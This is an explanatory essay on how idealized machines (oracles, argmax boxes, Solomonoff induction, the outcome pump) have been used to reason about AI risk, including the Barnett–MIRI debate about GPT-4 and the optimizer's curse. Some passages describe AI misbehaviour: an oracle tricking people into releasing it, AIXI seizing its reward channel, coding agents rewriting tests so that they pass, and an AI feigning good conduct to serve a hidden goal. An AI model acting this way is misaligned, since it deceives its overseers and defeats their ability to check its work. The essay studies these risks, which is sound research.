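# Oracles, argmax boxes and universal predictors as models for reasoning about AI risk

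## What an idealized machine is and how it is used in arguments about AI risk

An idealized machine is a deliberately simplified model of an AI, often given unlimited computing power, that researchers use to draw conclusions about real systems. Much of the theory of AI risk developed this way. In the 2000s and early 2010s, nobody knew how to build a machine with general intelligence, so theorists reasoned about machines they could define, such as an oracle that answers any question, a box that returns the highest-scoring plan, and a predictor that weighs every computable hypothesis. Researchers can now check those conclusions against language models and the agents that companies build from them.

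The method is older than the worry about AI, and its defenders like to explain it with computer chess.

### From Poe to Deep Blue

In the 1830s Americans puzzled over a chess-playing automaton built by Baron Kempelen and exhibited by a showman named Maelzel. In *Maelzel's Chess-Player* (Southern Literary Messenger, April 1836), Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could do what this one appeared to do. He accepted that gears could carry out a calculation, as they did in Charles Babbage's calculating machine, because each step necessarily follows from the one before, but he said that no chess move is determined by the position in this way. Even if the automaton's own moves were, its opponent's free choices would interrupt the sequence. Poe concluded that a person was operating the automaton from inside, and thought one could prove this mathematically without looking. He was right that a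 person was inside, but wrong that a machine couldn't play chess.

Claude Shannon's *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950) describes a program that would play perfectly. From the present position, it lists every legal move, then every reply to each, and so on to the end of every possible game. Every game ends because fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move make a draw. The program marks each final position +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, then works backward. A position gets the highest value among the positions that can follow it if the machine is to move, and the lowest if the opponent is. The machine then plays a move that leads to the position with the highest value. The program handles the opponent's free will, which Poe thought made a chess-playing machine impossible, by considering every legal reply.

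Nobody could run this program. Shannon estimated that a typical position has about 30 legal moves and a typical game lasts 40 moves a side, which gives about 10¹²⁰ lines of play. A machine that examined one line every microsecond would need more than 10⁹⁰ years to choose its first move. Storing the right move for every position in a dictionary would be equally impractical, because it would need roughly 10⁴³ entries.

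Shannon therefore turned to approximation. His program would score a position by counting material (nine for a queen, five for a rook, three for a bishop or knight, one for a pawn) and adding small corrections for mobility and pawn structure. It would look a few moves ahead and pick the move that led to the best score. Shannon pointed out that this score is misleading in the middle of an exchange. When White captures a queen, the count puts White a queen ahead, even though Black will recapture on the next move. A program that maximizes the count has to keep searching until the position is quiet, or it will choose moves for advantages that do not exist.

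Forty-seven years later, IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3.5 games to 2.5. Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2001), who built it, reported in *Deep Blue* that it used 480 special-purpose chips and searched an average of 126 million positions a second in the longer searches. At that speed, visiting each of Shannon's 10⁴³ positions once would take more than 10²⁷ years. The machine looked at every line to a depth of about twelve half-moves and followed forcing lines much further, because strong human players calculate deeper than any uniform search can go. After an earlier version lost in 1996, the team judged the search good enough and spent most of its time on the scoring function, which grew to over 8,000 features. Deep Blue still searched part of Shannon's tree, but it relied on selective search and a scoring function, neither of which Shannon's ideal program needed.

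### The case for unlimited computing

In *Unbounded analysis*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), names this method and defines it as working out what a program would do if it had more computing power than any physical computer could supply. Someone with an unbounded solution to a problem may still be 47 years from a practical one. But anyone who cannot solve a problem with infinite computing power cannot solve it with less, and Yudkowsky argues that someone who cannot state a program that would work even in principle is confused about what the work consists of.

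Nate Soares, then MIRI's director, built a research programme on that thought. In *MIRI's Approach* (2015), he asks the reader to imagine programming a computer the size of Jupiter, with access to the internet and some robotic factories, to fill the universe with as much diamond as possible. Brute force would solve much of this problem. The computer could treat every program up to some length as a hypothesis about the world, discard those that contradict its observations, and favour the shorter ones among those that remain. If the environment supplied a score, the computer could then search for the actions that these programs associate with the highest score. But the environment supplies no score for diamond, so the computer has to count the carbon atoms inside its hypotheses, which are opaque programs that emit predictions. It is unclear where such a program represents a carbon atom, or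 what happens to the goal when the model describes protons, neutrons and electrons instead of atoms. Soares concluded that more computing power would not solve these problems and that theorists should work on them.

The argument's logic is hard to fault. A program that works on a real computer also works on an imaginary larger one, so anyone who has the practical solution also has the unlimited one. But engineers can "solve" a problem in practice without gaining the understanding that unbounded analysis was meant to supply. They can train a neural network that plays chess or writes English, yet nobody can then write down the procedure it follows, as Shannon did for chess. Soares considered this possibility in the discussion under the post. Asked how an intelligent machine builds its picture of the world, a programmer from the future might show us the algorithm, or might call it "just a big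 neural net that I trained for a long time". Soares strongly expected an algorithm, but a developer of language models in 2026 could give only the second answer.

That leaves open whether it is safe to go ahead without the understanding, which was MIRI's real concern. Soares's evidence is an experiment by Bird and Layzell (2002), who used a genetic algorithm to design an oscillating circuit. One of the resulting circuits did not use the capacitors, but used its tracks as a radio receiver and amplified a signal from a nearby computer. The researchers would not have foreseen this if they had tested the algorithm only on a simulated board with the features they thought relevant. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, conclude that testing needs theory behind it, just as confidence in a chess heuristic needs an understanding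 of trees and backtracking. But the example is also a reason for caution about idealized models, because they too include only the features that somebody thought relevant.

Yudkowsky adds more practical reasons, the first being that an exact specification makes criticism harder to evade. Marcus Hutter's AIXI, an idealized agent that combines universal prediction with exhaustive search for reward, was completely defined, so when critics pointed out that it would try to seize its own reward channel, nobody could reply that they had meant something else. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* makes a similar point about design, arguing that future AI is an informal concept and that until a well-defined algorithm takes its place, "all design and analysis would be hand-waving". Yudkowsky also suspects that very capable agents will have fewer quirks. Early chess programs made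 moves that seemed to reflect the quirks of their algorithms, while modern ones, to a human eye, just make good moves. Finally, the AI of the day could not exhibit many of the behaviours that worried theorists, so those behaviours could only be studied on paper. This last reason is now dated, and a reader's note under *Unbounded analysis* observes that its "current" algorithms are those of a decade ago.

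Another defence of idealized machines is that they represent the worst case. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) treats its machine as arbitrarily intelligent because a safety measure that holds in the hardest case will also hold in easier ones. Paul Christiano, who researches alignment algorithms, reasons similarly in *My research methodology*: an algorithm that is supposed to work everywhere must work in extreme toy cases, and these are quick to think through even when nobody knows what future AI will look like. This is a good reason to demand a lot of a safety design, but it doesn't support a forecast, because a design's failure in the worst case is little evidence that it will fail in practice. People arguing about AI risk have used idealized machines both to test safety designs and to make forecasts, often without noting when they switch.

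### Three machines

An oracle is an AI that affects the world only by answering questions. *Thinking inside the box*, an early paper on controlling such systems, gives essentially this definition. The definition limits how the AI can act but doesn't specify how it chooses its answers. Armstrong and O'Rourke fill that gap with a small formal model. After a human asks a question, the oracle selects one output from a set {o₁, o₂, …, oₙ, e}. Most outputs end the episode. The output e is a message that persuades or tricks someone into releasing the oracle, which earns it the highest possible reward. Any intelligent oracle in this model picks e, because the model assumes that such a message exists and that release is rewarded. Their paper calls both assumptions deliberately pessimistic.

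An argmax box examines every available option and returns the one with the highest score. The thing that assigns the score is the grader, which may be a mathematical function, a trained model or a person. If P is the set of all possible plans and g(p) is the score that the grader gives to plan p, the rule of choice is:

chosen plan = argmax g(p), over all p in P

"Argmax" means the argument, here the plan, at which the function reaches its maximum. A commenter on the essay *Don't design agents which exploit adversarial inputs* wrote the rule as program code that lists all the plans, applies the grader to each, and returns the plan with the highest score. Shannon's perfect chess player does this at every move with an exact grader. The material count is an inexact grader, and the phantom queen shows how a maximizer treats an error in the score. The strong part of the definition is "all possible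 plans", which covers plans that no person would think of, including any that score well for a bad reason.

Solomonoff induction is a method of prediction that Ray Solomonoff introduced in the 1960s. It treats whatever it observes as a string of bits that some unknown program is printing. It considers every program consistent with the data and gives shorter programs more weight. Wan and Mei (2025), in *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction*, state the formula. For any string x,

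M(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)), summed over every program p whose output begins with x

where ℓ(p) is the length of the program in bits and the programs run on some fixed universal machine, an abstract computer that can run any program. The weights 2^(−ℓ(p)), which each program carries before any data arrive, make up the universal prior. The probability that the next bit is 1 is then M(x followed by 1) divided by M(x).

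Suppose the data so far are the pair 01 repeated fifty times, and that only two programs fit. One is 20 bits long and prints 01 forever. The other is 30 bits long and prints 01 fifty times, then only 1s. Their weights are 2⁻²⁰ and 2⁻³⁰, so the shorter program has 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times the weight of the longer one, and the predictor gives a probability of about 99.9 percent that the next bit is 0. If the next bit is 1 instead, the longer program immediately gets all the weight, because the predictor rules out any program that has printed a wrong bit, however short it is.

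*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) presents the prior as a combination of two old principles, Occam's preference for simple explanations and Epicurus's advice to keep every explanation that fits the facts. No computer can calculate the prior exactly, because some programs keep running without printing anything more, and no general procedure can identify them. One can approximate M(x) from below by running more programs for longer, but can never know how close the approximation is. The predictor is also separate from what it predicts. As Soares and Fallenstein describe it, the predictor receives one bit a turn, guesses the next, and has no other contact with the world. Because the sum includes every program, it includes some whose output comes from reasoning agents with aims of their own, which has led to a worry about hostile hypotheses in the prior.

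### Pitfalls and an early objection

*Unbounded analysis* identifies the method's classic pitfall, which is that nobody can run the code. A programmer soon discovers that an idea is muddled because the program crashes or can't be written, but a theorist who has a symbol for the idea can go on for years without noticing. Yudkowsky imagines a philosopher of chess who writes about the "ideal goodness" of each move, denotes it by a Greek letter and never says how to calculate it. To avoid this, Yudkowsky recommends repeatedly asking whether one could write the program, given a big enough computer.

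A simplification can also remove what made the problem hard. MIRI spent years studying tiling agents, which build successors with the same goals as themselves. One solution has the agent check its successor's behavior by simulating it exactly. But the agent must then be larger than its successor, so each generation has to be weaker than the last. This also avoids the real difficulty, which is trusting a mind whose actions the agent cannot work out in advance. Yudkowsky considers it a warning sign when a paper was too easy to write. The remedy is to state what the simplification left out and make it a requirement of the next attempt.

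An idealized model can also leave a difficulty unsolved by hiding it in an extra term. We have a good account of an agent with unlimited computing power that stands outside its world and maximizes a reward signal. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an essay on agents that are part of the world they act in, calls such agents "dualistic". AIXI, for example, is uncomputable, while its environments are computable, and the two interact only through fixed channels. This account doesn't cover an agent that is a physical object and could drop an anvil on its own head. A theorist may write that such an agent maximizes expected reward plus a term for all the effects of its actions on its own hardware. The formula looks complete, but nobody knows how to compute the added term.

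Yudkowsky distinguishes unlimited computing power from what the essay calls unrealism: perfect knowledge of the environment, the ability to simulate all of it, a world that doesn't change while the agent thinks, and a sealed boundary between agent and world. This distinction matters because critics may attack an argument for assuming unlimited computing power when it depends on the sealed boundary, or vice versa.

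Critics outside MIRI had a more basic complaint, that assuming unlimited computing removes what makes intelligence hard. With enough computing, a short program can play perfect chess, and another can do universal prediction. Nearly everything of interest in Deep Blue, from the selective search to the 8,000 features, exists because computing time was limited. In the comments under *MIRI's Approach*, Jacob Cannell suggested that lots of computing might even make a problem harder, by tempting the theorist to project the whole future of the world in detail. Soares answered that one can always leave the spare computing power unused. That doesn't address another commenter's objection, that the assumption may send the theorist looking in the wrong place even if it does the program no harm. The commenter's example was the diamond puzzle. A machine with infinite resources can replace all its rough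 models of the world with a single exact one, and so we ask what happens to its goal when the exact model contains no carbon atoms. A real system would keep several models at different levels and switch between them as the task required, so its goal would never depend on one true model. It would still have to connect its models to one another, but the commenter thought researchers in experimental machine learning were best placed to solve that problem and would do so as a normal part of building capable AI.

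Soares replied with the example of the expert systems of the 1970s, which ran on large collections of ad hoc rules. Their builders could have said that the world was too messy for theory, but Judea Pearl and others then worked out probabilistic graphical models, which replaced a whole class of those rules with a principled method. Cannell disputed this history, arguing that graphical models displaced expert systems in a few fields such as medical diagnosis, and that neural networks finally replaced expert systems almost everywhere. Later developments have supported Cannell's view of how capable AI would arrive. Language models came from training ever larger networks on ever more data, without a formal theory of world-models coming first. It is much less clear who was right about risk. A claim about what a system has reason to do might hold however the system works internally, or it might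 depend on exhaustive search, which real systems don't perform. We can begin to tell which is true only by examining how real systems are made.

### How language models are trained

A language model begins as a neural network with random settings. In pretraining, engineers split an enormous body of text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and feed it to the network in stretches. For each stretch, the network produces a probability for every token that could come next. The training program then computes a penalty, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of one half gives a penalty of about 0.7, and a probability of one in a hundred gives about 4.6. The program then slightly adjusts each of the network's many billions of numerical weights in the direction that would have made the penalty smaller. Over trillions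 of tokens, the network learns to predict text very well. It also learns grammar, facts, styles of argument and considerable skill at reasoning, because all of these help it predict the next token. Nobody gives the network a list of hypotheses or specifies goals for it during this process.

A pretrained network continues text but does not reliably answer questions or finish tasks. Developers usually train it next on examples of good answers and then use reinforcement learning, which makes behaviour more likely when a high score, called reward, follows it. The model attempts a task several times, and a grader scores each attempt. The grader may be a program that checks a mathematical answer or runs tests on computer code, or a second network trained on people's judgements to predict which of two replies they prefer. The algorithm raises the probability of the steps in attempts that scored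 well and lowers it for the rest, often with a penalty for moving too far from the model's earlier behaviour. This changes the policy, the rule that determines what an agent does in each situation. If an attempt earned its score in a way the designers did not intend, which is known as reward hacking, the algorithm reinforces that too. To make an agent, developers connect the model to other software in a loop, so that the model writes a command, the software runs it and the result comes back as more text. In ordinary use, the model usually receives no reward and draws each token from the probabilities produced by its training.

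None of the three machines matches this closely. A chatbot resembles an oracle until somebody connects it to tools. Reinforcement learning uses a grader, but it compares only a handful of attempts that the model was already likely to make, while the argmax box compares every option. Pretraining looks most like Solomonoff induction, though researchers disagree about how close the likeness is. Wan and Mei argue that language models are computable approximations to it. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (January 2026) takes the opposite position in its title. *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention* (2026) explains that the transformer, the design behind most language models, learns numerical representations of tokens and combines them according to context, and never enumerates programs that might have generated the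 data.

The best experimental evidence comes from *Learning Universal Predictors* (2024), in which Grau-Moya and colleagues trained networks on the output of programs running on a universal machine, the kind of data that Solomonoff's theory is about. They proved that the training procedure converges to Solomonoff induction in the limit. In practice, larger networks did better, and large transformers applied what they had learned to other tasks. So a network can move toward universal prediction if it is given the right training data. Human writing is a different kind of data, and the experiment does not show which programs, if any, a model trained on it has implicitly learned to favour.

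### Judging whether a conclusion carries over

In Galilean idealization, a theorist deliberately distorts a situation to make it tractable and expects to remove the distortion later. Galileo, for example, asked how a body would fall without air resistance, which can be added back afterwards. The theorist hopes that each correction will change the answer only slightly and preserve its general form. This happened in chess, where engineers limited how far ahead the program searched, replaced exact values with estimates and searched some branches further than others. After each change, the result was still recognizably descended from Shannon's program. Nobody has found a comparable series of small steps from AIXI to a language model. An argument about AIXI may still hold for language models, but the success of idealization in chess is not evidence that it does.

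We can test the robustness of a conclusion by relaxing one assumption of the model and checking whether the conclusion still holds. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) gives an example. Solomonoff's sum depends on the choice of universal machine, which is in effect a choice of programming language, and a program that is short in one language may be long in another. This hardly matters for prediction, because a translator between the languages has a fixed length and so changes the error bounds only by a constant. For AIXI, however, the paper describes unlucky or adversarial choices that make the agent misbehave drastically. A predictor sees the next bit whatever it guessed, but an agent sees only the results of its own actions and may never take the action that would correct it. Relaxing the assumption of infinite computing power also matters, because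 the predictions of two such priors converge as data accumulate, but those of their computable approximations do not always do so.

With real systems, the test can be run as an experiment. When an argument attributes bad behaviour to a flawed grader or to a goal, researchers can repair the grader or remove the goal and see whether the behaviour stops. If it continues, it has some other cause.

A conclusion about an idealized machine can receive one of four verdicts when it is compared with real systems. The first is that it transferred by the stated mechanism, meaning that it holds for real systems for the reason the argument gave. Shannon held that a machine could play good chess by searching a tree of moves and taking the branch with the best score, and Deep Blue beat Kasparov that way. The second is that the conclusion came true by another mechanism. Poe concluded that a man was hidden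 in the cabinet of Maelzel's chess automaton because machines cannot play chess. He was right about the man, but Deep Blue shows that his reason was wrong. The difference matters in practice because a precaution aimed at the wrong cause may do nothing.

An argument misled if its conclusion proved false of real systems, or if it led people to pursue a danger or a remedy that did not apply to them. Shannon describes two players of unlimited intellect who look at the board for a moment and then either resign or agree a draw. His description is correct for such players but useless for predicting what happens when two strong chess programs play each other. The remaining verdict is "not yet tested", for arguments whose conditions have not arisen, perhaps because they concern a machine far more capable than any now running. Defenders can easily misuse this verdict, because they can always say that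 a more powerful machine is needed. It is fair only if the argument includes a description of what the machine must be able to do before the predicted behaviour should appear, so that people can notice when one can do it.

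## The outcome pump: a machine that grants wishes literally

The outcome pump is the simplest of the imaginary machines in the literature on AI risk because it has no mind. *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (Yudkowsky, 2007) describes it as a device containing a tiny time machine that resets time unless a specified outcome occurs. If you connect its sensors to a coin, specify heads and flip the coin, you will see heads, because the pump resets every history in which the coin lands tails. The pump cannot break the laws of physics, and if you ask for an outcome that is too improbable, the time machine breaks down before that outcome occurs.

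The user can also give different outcomes different chances of a reset. In Yudkowsky's example, the pump resets 99 percent of the histories in which the coin lands heads and 1 percent of those in which it lands tails, so the odds move from even to 99 to 1 in favour of tails. In general, if P(f) is the probability that a future f would have without the pump, and r(f) is the probability that the pump resets it, then

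probability of f with the pump ∝ P(f) × (1 − r(f))

where ∝ means "is proportional to". Someone who wants as much as possible of something, such as money from a mysterious machine that spits it out, makes r fall as the amount rises. The pump then favours large amounts, even if nobody knows how large they can get.

### The burning building

Imagine that you use a wheelchair, your aged mother is trapped in a burning building, and you have an outcome pump. The pump can't take instructions in English, but it has a scanner and can match patterns. You hold up a photograph of your mother's head and shoulders, have the pump select the rest of her body, and set the chance of a reset to fall as she gets further from the building's centre. The gas main then explodes and throws her body high into the air. The pump has worked as specified, because the explosion moves her rapidly away from the centre.

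The pump has an emergency button for users who regret a wish. If somebody presses it, the pump resets that history with a probability of nearly 1. This makes pressing the button improbable without making regret improbable, so the button is a poor safeguard. For example, a burning beam could fall on a user who is reaching for it.

Each condition you add to the wish rules out only a disaster you have already thought of. If you forbid explosions by making a reset likely whenever the building's materials spread over too large a volume, your mother could fall out of a second-storey window and break her neck. If you require her to be outside the building's boundaries, the walls might crumble until the building has no boundaries, or the fire might burn itself out and a rescue worker might carry out her body.

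You might do better to wish for what you originally wanted, that your mother go on living. But she could survive with horrible burns, so you also have to specify her health. She could come out healthy but traumatized, if a giant purple monster seized her and carried her out. You can't just forbid that, because you would still prefer the monster to her burning to death. A wormhole that dropped her on a desert island would save her life but cut her off from everyone she knows. Other people and things matter too. You would accept the death of the family dog to save her but would rather avoid it, and you would not trade another person's life for hers. Yudkowsky then asks whether you would give up a convicted murderer's life or every copy of a Bach fugue to save her, and whether it matters if she has only eighteen months to live anyway. To settle such questions, the pump would need your ranking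 of all possible outcomes, and you cannot know in advance which parts of the ranking it will need.

A human rescuer needs none of these instructions, because a human would never think of blowing up the building. Yudkowsky compares the pump's user to some early biologists who believed that selection for small populations would lead animals to limit their own breeding. When researchers enforced such selection in the laboratory, the result was cannibalism, especially of immature females. The biologists had considered only the solutions they would have used themselves.

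Yudkowsky concludes that "There is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality." "Smaller" here refers to length. All the judgements you would make about possible outcomes could be written as a finite computer program. The length of the shortest such program is their Kolmogorov complexity, the same measure of simplicity that Solomonoff induction uses. Yudkowsky argues that this length is finite but not small. A safe wish must therefore include everything the wisher cares about, because the machine supplies none of it. A genie that shared all your standards would be safe, but you could just tell it to do what you should wish for, and would not really need to tell it anything.

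The weak point of the argument is the assumption that the machine supplies nothing. The formula above shows that the pump starts with P(f), the ordinary likelihood of events. Suppose that a rescue by firefighters is 1,000 times as likely as a gas explosion. If you ask only that your mother be outside, both outcomes satisfy the wish, and the rescue remains 1,000 times as likely. If you reward distance so steeply that the explosion escapes a reset 10,000 times as often as the rescue, the explosion becomes ten times as likely as the rescue. A modest wish can be fairly safe in a place where things usually go well, but the danger grows as the user rewards an incomplete measure more steeply. Yudkowsky's building is not such a place, because nobody is near enough to hear a cry for help. A language model also starts from probabilities, but it learned them from human writing, in which people very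 rarely rescue someone by blowing up the house.

### Three claims about AI

Readers have taken three different claims about AI from this story: that a powerful AI will not understand what we mean, that it will understand but not care, and that human values are hard to write into a formal goal. People easily confuse these claims because each would explain why the mother dies. The pump illustrates only the third, since it takes no English instructions that it could misunderstand and has no representation of your real wishes that it could ignore.

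In May 2024 Yudkowsky added a note at the top of the essay, complaining that people were citing it as proof that MIRI had expected superintelligent machines to have trouble understanding or predicting human values. He wrote that the example was "not about an Artificial Intelligence literally at all" and that its point was the algorithmic complexity of human values. He said that complexity matters to a larger argument because it bears on what one would have to get a superintelligence to want.

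By then the essay had become part of a dispute about GPT-4, the language model that OpenAI released in March 2023. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Matthew Barnett (2023) argued that GPT-4 should make MIRI's researchers more optimistic. Barnett agreed that they had never expected AI to lack an understanding of human values. His argument was about what they called value identification, the problem of "pinpointing valuable outcomes to an advanced agent". An AI that understands our values might still lie about them or stay silent, whereas a solution to value identification would be a function that anyone could use to find out how good any outcome is.

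Barnett thought GPT-4 was on the way to being such a function. It gave reasonable answers to ethical questions and generally did what people intended instead of what they literally said. Barnett expected that people would soon be able to describe or show an outcome to a more advanced model, ask whether it was good, and trust the answer about as much as an ordinary person's. Barnett did not claim that this would make an AI care about the answer, but argued that if one of the two problems MIRI had described as hard was turning out to be fairly easy, the whole task was easier than MIRI had thought.

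One could object that an ordinary person's judgement is too low a standard for a very powerful machine. Barnett replied that the standard came from Yudkowsky's own essay, where Yudkowsky refers to the judgements "you would make" and says they are in your brain.

### The replies from MIRI

Yudkowsky, Soares and their MIRI colleague Rob Bensinger all joined the argument that followed. In the discussion under *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Yudkowsky distinguished what an AI can predict from what it prefers. He took it for granted that a superintelligence would predict our judgements well. The complexity of our values matters, he argued, because all of it has to get into the AI's preferences, and nobody knows how to put even something simple there reliably. He compared better prediction to smoother ball bearings in a perpetual motion machine, which might be part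 of the machine if it could be built but are no reason to expect that it can be.

Barnett had accepted a summary of the argument that said a very short piece of code could now point to human values by calling GPT-4 and asking it what is good. Bensinger asked how GPT-4 would help, since a short piece of code could just as well dial a random phone number and ask whoever picked up. Another participant objected that a stranger is slower than the AI and doesn't know the context, whereas a language model can be part of the AI and follow its reasoning at every step. This answers the analogy well, but it doesn't explain why the rest of the system would act on the model's advice.

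Soares's objection was about the quality of the function. It is easy to know that you should call an ambulance when a woman is in labour and your car has a flat tyre, but much harder to identify a goal that remains good when a powerful machine pursues it as far as it can. In Soares's view, people can't do that directly either, however well they answer ethical questions. If that is right, Barnett's comparison with an ordinary person is the wrong test, because GPT-4 could match people on every dilemma they gave it and still not supply a goal that was safe to maximize.

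Bensinger also gave a reason why it should be harder to make an AI care about human morality than to make it understand human morality. False beliefs cause mistakes, and an AI that reasons badly about economics will probably reason badly about other subjects too. Almost any pressure to perform well therefore improves its picture of the world, including its picture of human morality. Bad preferences do not cause such mistakes, since an AI that places no value on human welfare can be just as good at astrophysics.

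A commenter pointed out that developers choose what training rewards, and that if half of the training examples reward good conduct, training will correct bad conduct just as it corrects false beliefs. Bensinger replied that an AI with some unrelated goal might behave well because it had worked out that doing so would serve that goal, and training could not separate it from a sincere AI. This possibility is a serious worry because it is hard to rule out by watching what a model does, but for the same reason good behaviour can never be strong evidence against it. In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, Barnett accepted that GPT-4 might only be feigning its ethics, but thought it more plausible that good behaviour generalizes as other learned properties do. He did not infer from this that smarter-than-human AI would be easy to align.

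One commenter defending MIRI's position conceded that the central role of language models was "a small update in favor of alignment success", because an AI might do its thinking in sentences that people can read. But the commenter saw the success of deep learning as a much larger reason for pessimism, because neural networks are so opaque. The commenter added that the goals one would want to give a superintelligence, such as having little impact on the world or accepting correction, are not ordinary human values and so would not be in the training data. Another commenter answered that people do write about these ideas, and that a model can learn them from that writing.

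### What the older texts claimed

MIRI's older writings settle part of this dispute in Yudkowsky's favor, since they show that MIRI was not predicting a superintelligence unable to understand a request. A 2017 MIRI research agenda that Barnett quotes warns against relying on a system "intelligent enough to figure out the intended goals", because developers must also deliberately build it to pursue them. The agenda compares such a system to people who learn that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction but do not come to abhor contraceptives as a result.

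The texts also support Barnett, because MIRI presented specifying values as a serious difficulty in its own right. The same agenda calls writing out the operators' full intentions for a machine "implausible if not impossible, even for simple tasks". In a 2016 paper on value learning, Soares wrote that "Safely extracting preferences from a model of a human would be no easy task." In a 2017 talk, Soares described the scene in *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron and it floods the room. Soares called this "pretty realistic" as a depiction of AI, and said the first difficulty was that Mickey had left terms out of the broom's goal. The talk treated choosing a goal and getting the machine to pursue it as separate problems that both needed work.

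Bensinger says the cauldron example was meant to show that even a small task is hard to express as a ranking of all possible states of the world that a machine could safely maximize. He says it was never meant to show a machine misunderstanding the word "fill". His reading of the talk is fair, but it makes the example an argument about specification, which is how Barnett had used it.

The phrase "the genie knows, but doesn't care" has also changed its meaning. It is the title of a 2013 essay by Bensinger, who worried that programmers would write a flawed goal and that the AI would keep maximizing it even after becoming clever enough to see the flaw. As Barnett observes, such an AI cares about the goal it has but not about what its programmers meant. By 2023 MIRI's researchers were stressing a different problem: nobody can reliably aim an AI at any chosen goal, flawed or not. Soares had written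 that most of the difficulty lay in "pointing powerful cognition at anything at all". In both cases the AI doesn't care about the right thing, but a better description of human values would help only with the first.

People at MIRI were also wrong about timing. In 2010 someone remarked that controlling the Earth's destiny is "only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English", and Yudkowsky replied, "Well said." Bensinger later acknowledged that neither of them had expected AI to handle language as well as GPT-3 or GPT-4 so early. A reviewer of Barnett's post explained why this matters. The reviewer recalled that people in this circle knew in 2007 that a superintelligence could extract human values, but they expected it to kill everyone, so its ability would come too late to be useful. Language models could do a rough version of the job while still weak enough to be safe to use.

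### The claims and current models

The claim that a powerful AI will not understand what we mean has misled people. If you ask a current chatbot how to get your mother out of a burning building, it will tell you to call the fire service and will probably warn you not to go in after her. You do not have to add that you want her to come out alive. Models still misjudge what people want, especially when a request depends on facts that nobody has told them, though a person would often make the same mistake. But they do not ignore everything a request leaves unsaid, as the pump does, and they have improved a great deal since Barnett wrote about GPT-4. The claim's failure does not count against Yudkowsky's essay, which does not make it.

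The claim that human values are hard to write into a formal goal also holds for real AI systems, for the reason Yudkowsky gave. Nobody has produced a formula that ranks outcomes as a person would. The makers of language models did not try to write one, and instead trained networks on human writing and then on people's judgements of the results. When developers do rely on a short explicit criterion, a system can still satisfy it without doing what they wanted. For example, a coding agent told to make a set of tests pass will sometimes rewrite the tests, or write code that recognizes them and returns the expected answers, leaving the program broken.

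But this claim supports much less pessimism than it once did. Barnett concluded that the complexity of values shows only that an AI must learn them, and MIRI had already recommended learning in its agenda. MIRI compared human intentions to pictures of cats, which no programmer can define by a rule but a system can learn to recognize from examples. The success of language models suggests that learning a rough version of human values is fairly easy. It leaves open Soares's question of whether the learned version would remain safe if a powerful machine searched for whatever scored highest on it.

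Evidence from today's models is mixed on the claim that an AI will understand what we want but not care. In a later comment on the 2023 post, Barnett described the older fear as one of an AI that "would rigidly pursue the given goal to its logical extreme", and said that language models usually do what the user meant. This is right about ordinary use. An assistant asked to tidy a spreadsheet tidies it and stops, even though nobody told it to stop. If an AI could understand what we want without caring about it as easily as some readers of the essay supposed, we would expect to see many more assistants carry tasks further than their users wanted.

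Coding agents that tamper with their tests resemble Bensinger's genie, because the same models can usually explain why the user would object. The mechanism is different, though. The pump maximizes a goal that its user stated, and the genie maximizes a goal that its programmers wrote, but nobody told the coding agent to put passing tests above everything else. It tampers out of a habit that training rewarded, and the habit appears only in some situations. Giving the model a fuller account of human values would not remove the habit, since the model can usually already explain why tampering is wrong.

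The claim has not yet been tested on machines much more capable than these, but its defenders do state when they expect trouble. To the objection that engineers already train AI to do small tasks safely, Bensinger suggested replying that this will fail once systems can make plans that people cannot supervise. Vojta Kovarik, another participant in the discussion under Barnett's post, proposed a test that researchers can apply sooner. Kovarik thought that current models do care about our preferences, and that the open question is whether they do so robustly. Robust models would have no competing aims, carry the right lesson into new situations, and keep to it when connected to an agent that works hard at a goal for a long time. One result that would have changed Kovarik's mind was a model that users could not talk out of its rules, even without extra filters on its inputs or outputs.

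People are the best evidence that understanding where one's goals came from does not by itself change them. *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* (2026) gives a personal example. Its author learned as a teenager what evolution selects for and later seriously considered becoming a sperm donor to serve that end, but never got around to it. The author is devoted to a wife and child, and describes being strongly attached to the drives evolution gave us but only weakly to the reproductive success those drives promoted. The author has nevertheless become less worried about AI over the past five years, mainly because of the properties of language models, and guesses that the work of aligning AI is 10 to 20 percent done.

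## The argmax box: choosing the plan with the highest score

Soares doubted that a learned version of human values would stay safe if a powerful machine searched for whatever scored highest on it. The argmax box makes this doubt precise, because the outcome of its search depends on how selecting for high scores affects the grader's mistakes.

### The optimizer's curse

Suppose each plan has a true value V and the grader scores it U = V + X, where X is the grader's error. Let V and X be independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. This grader has no bias. If you choose a plan before seeing its score, the score is as likely to be too high as too low.

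That stops being true once the score decides which plan you look at. The sum of V and X has a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 1,000 draws from a standard normal distribution averages about 3.24, so the best of 1,000 scores averages about 4.58. How much of that is real? For normal variables with mean zero, the expected true value of a plan with score u is

E[V | U = u] = u × Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(X))

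Here the two variances are equal, so half of the winning score is true value and half is error. The winning plan is worth about 2.29 on average, and anyone who believes its score will expect about twice that.

Smith and Winkler (2006) named the effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*, a paper for decision analysts, who rank projects by estimated value and pick the top one. The online entry *Optimizer's curse* quotes their smallest example, in which three projects are all worth zero and the analyst's estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate is 0.85 on average, so the analyst expects a gain and gets nothing, even though each estimate is unbiased.

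Searching still helps despite the curse. A random plan in the first example is worth 0 on average, so the winner's true value of 2.29 is a large improvement, about 70 percent of what a perfect grader would have found. If the machine searches a million plans instead of 1,000, the winning score rises to about 6.88 and the winner's true value to about 3.44, so both the disappointment and the benefit grow.

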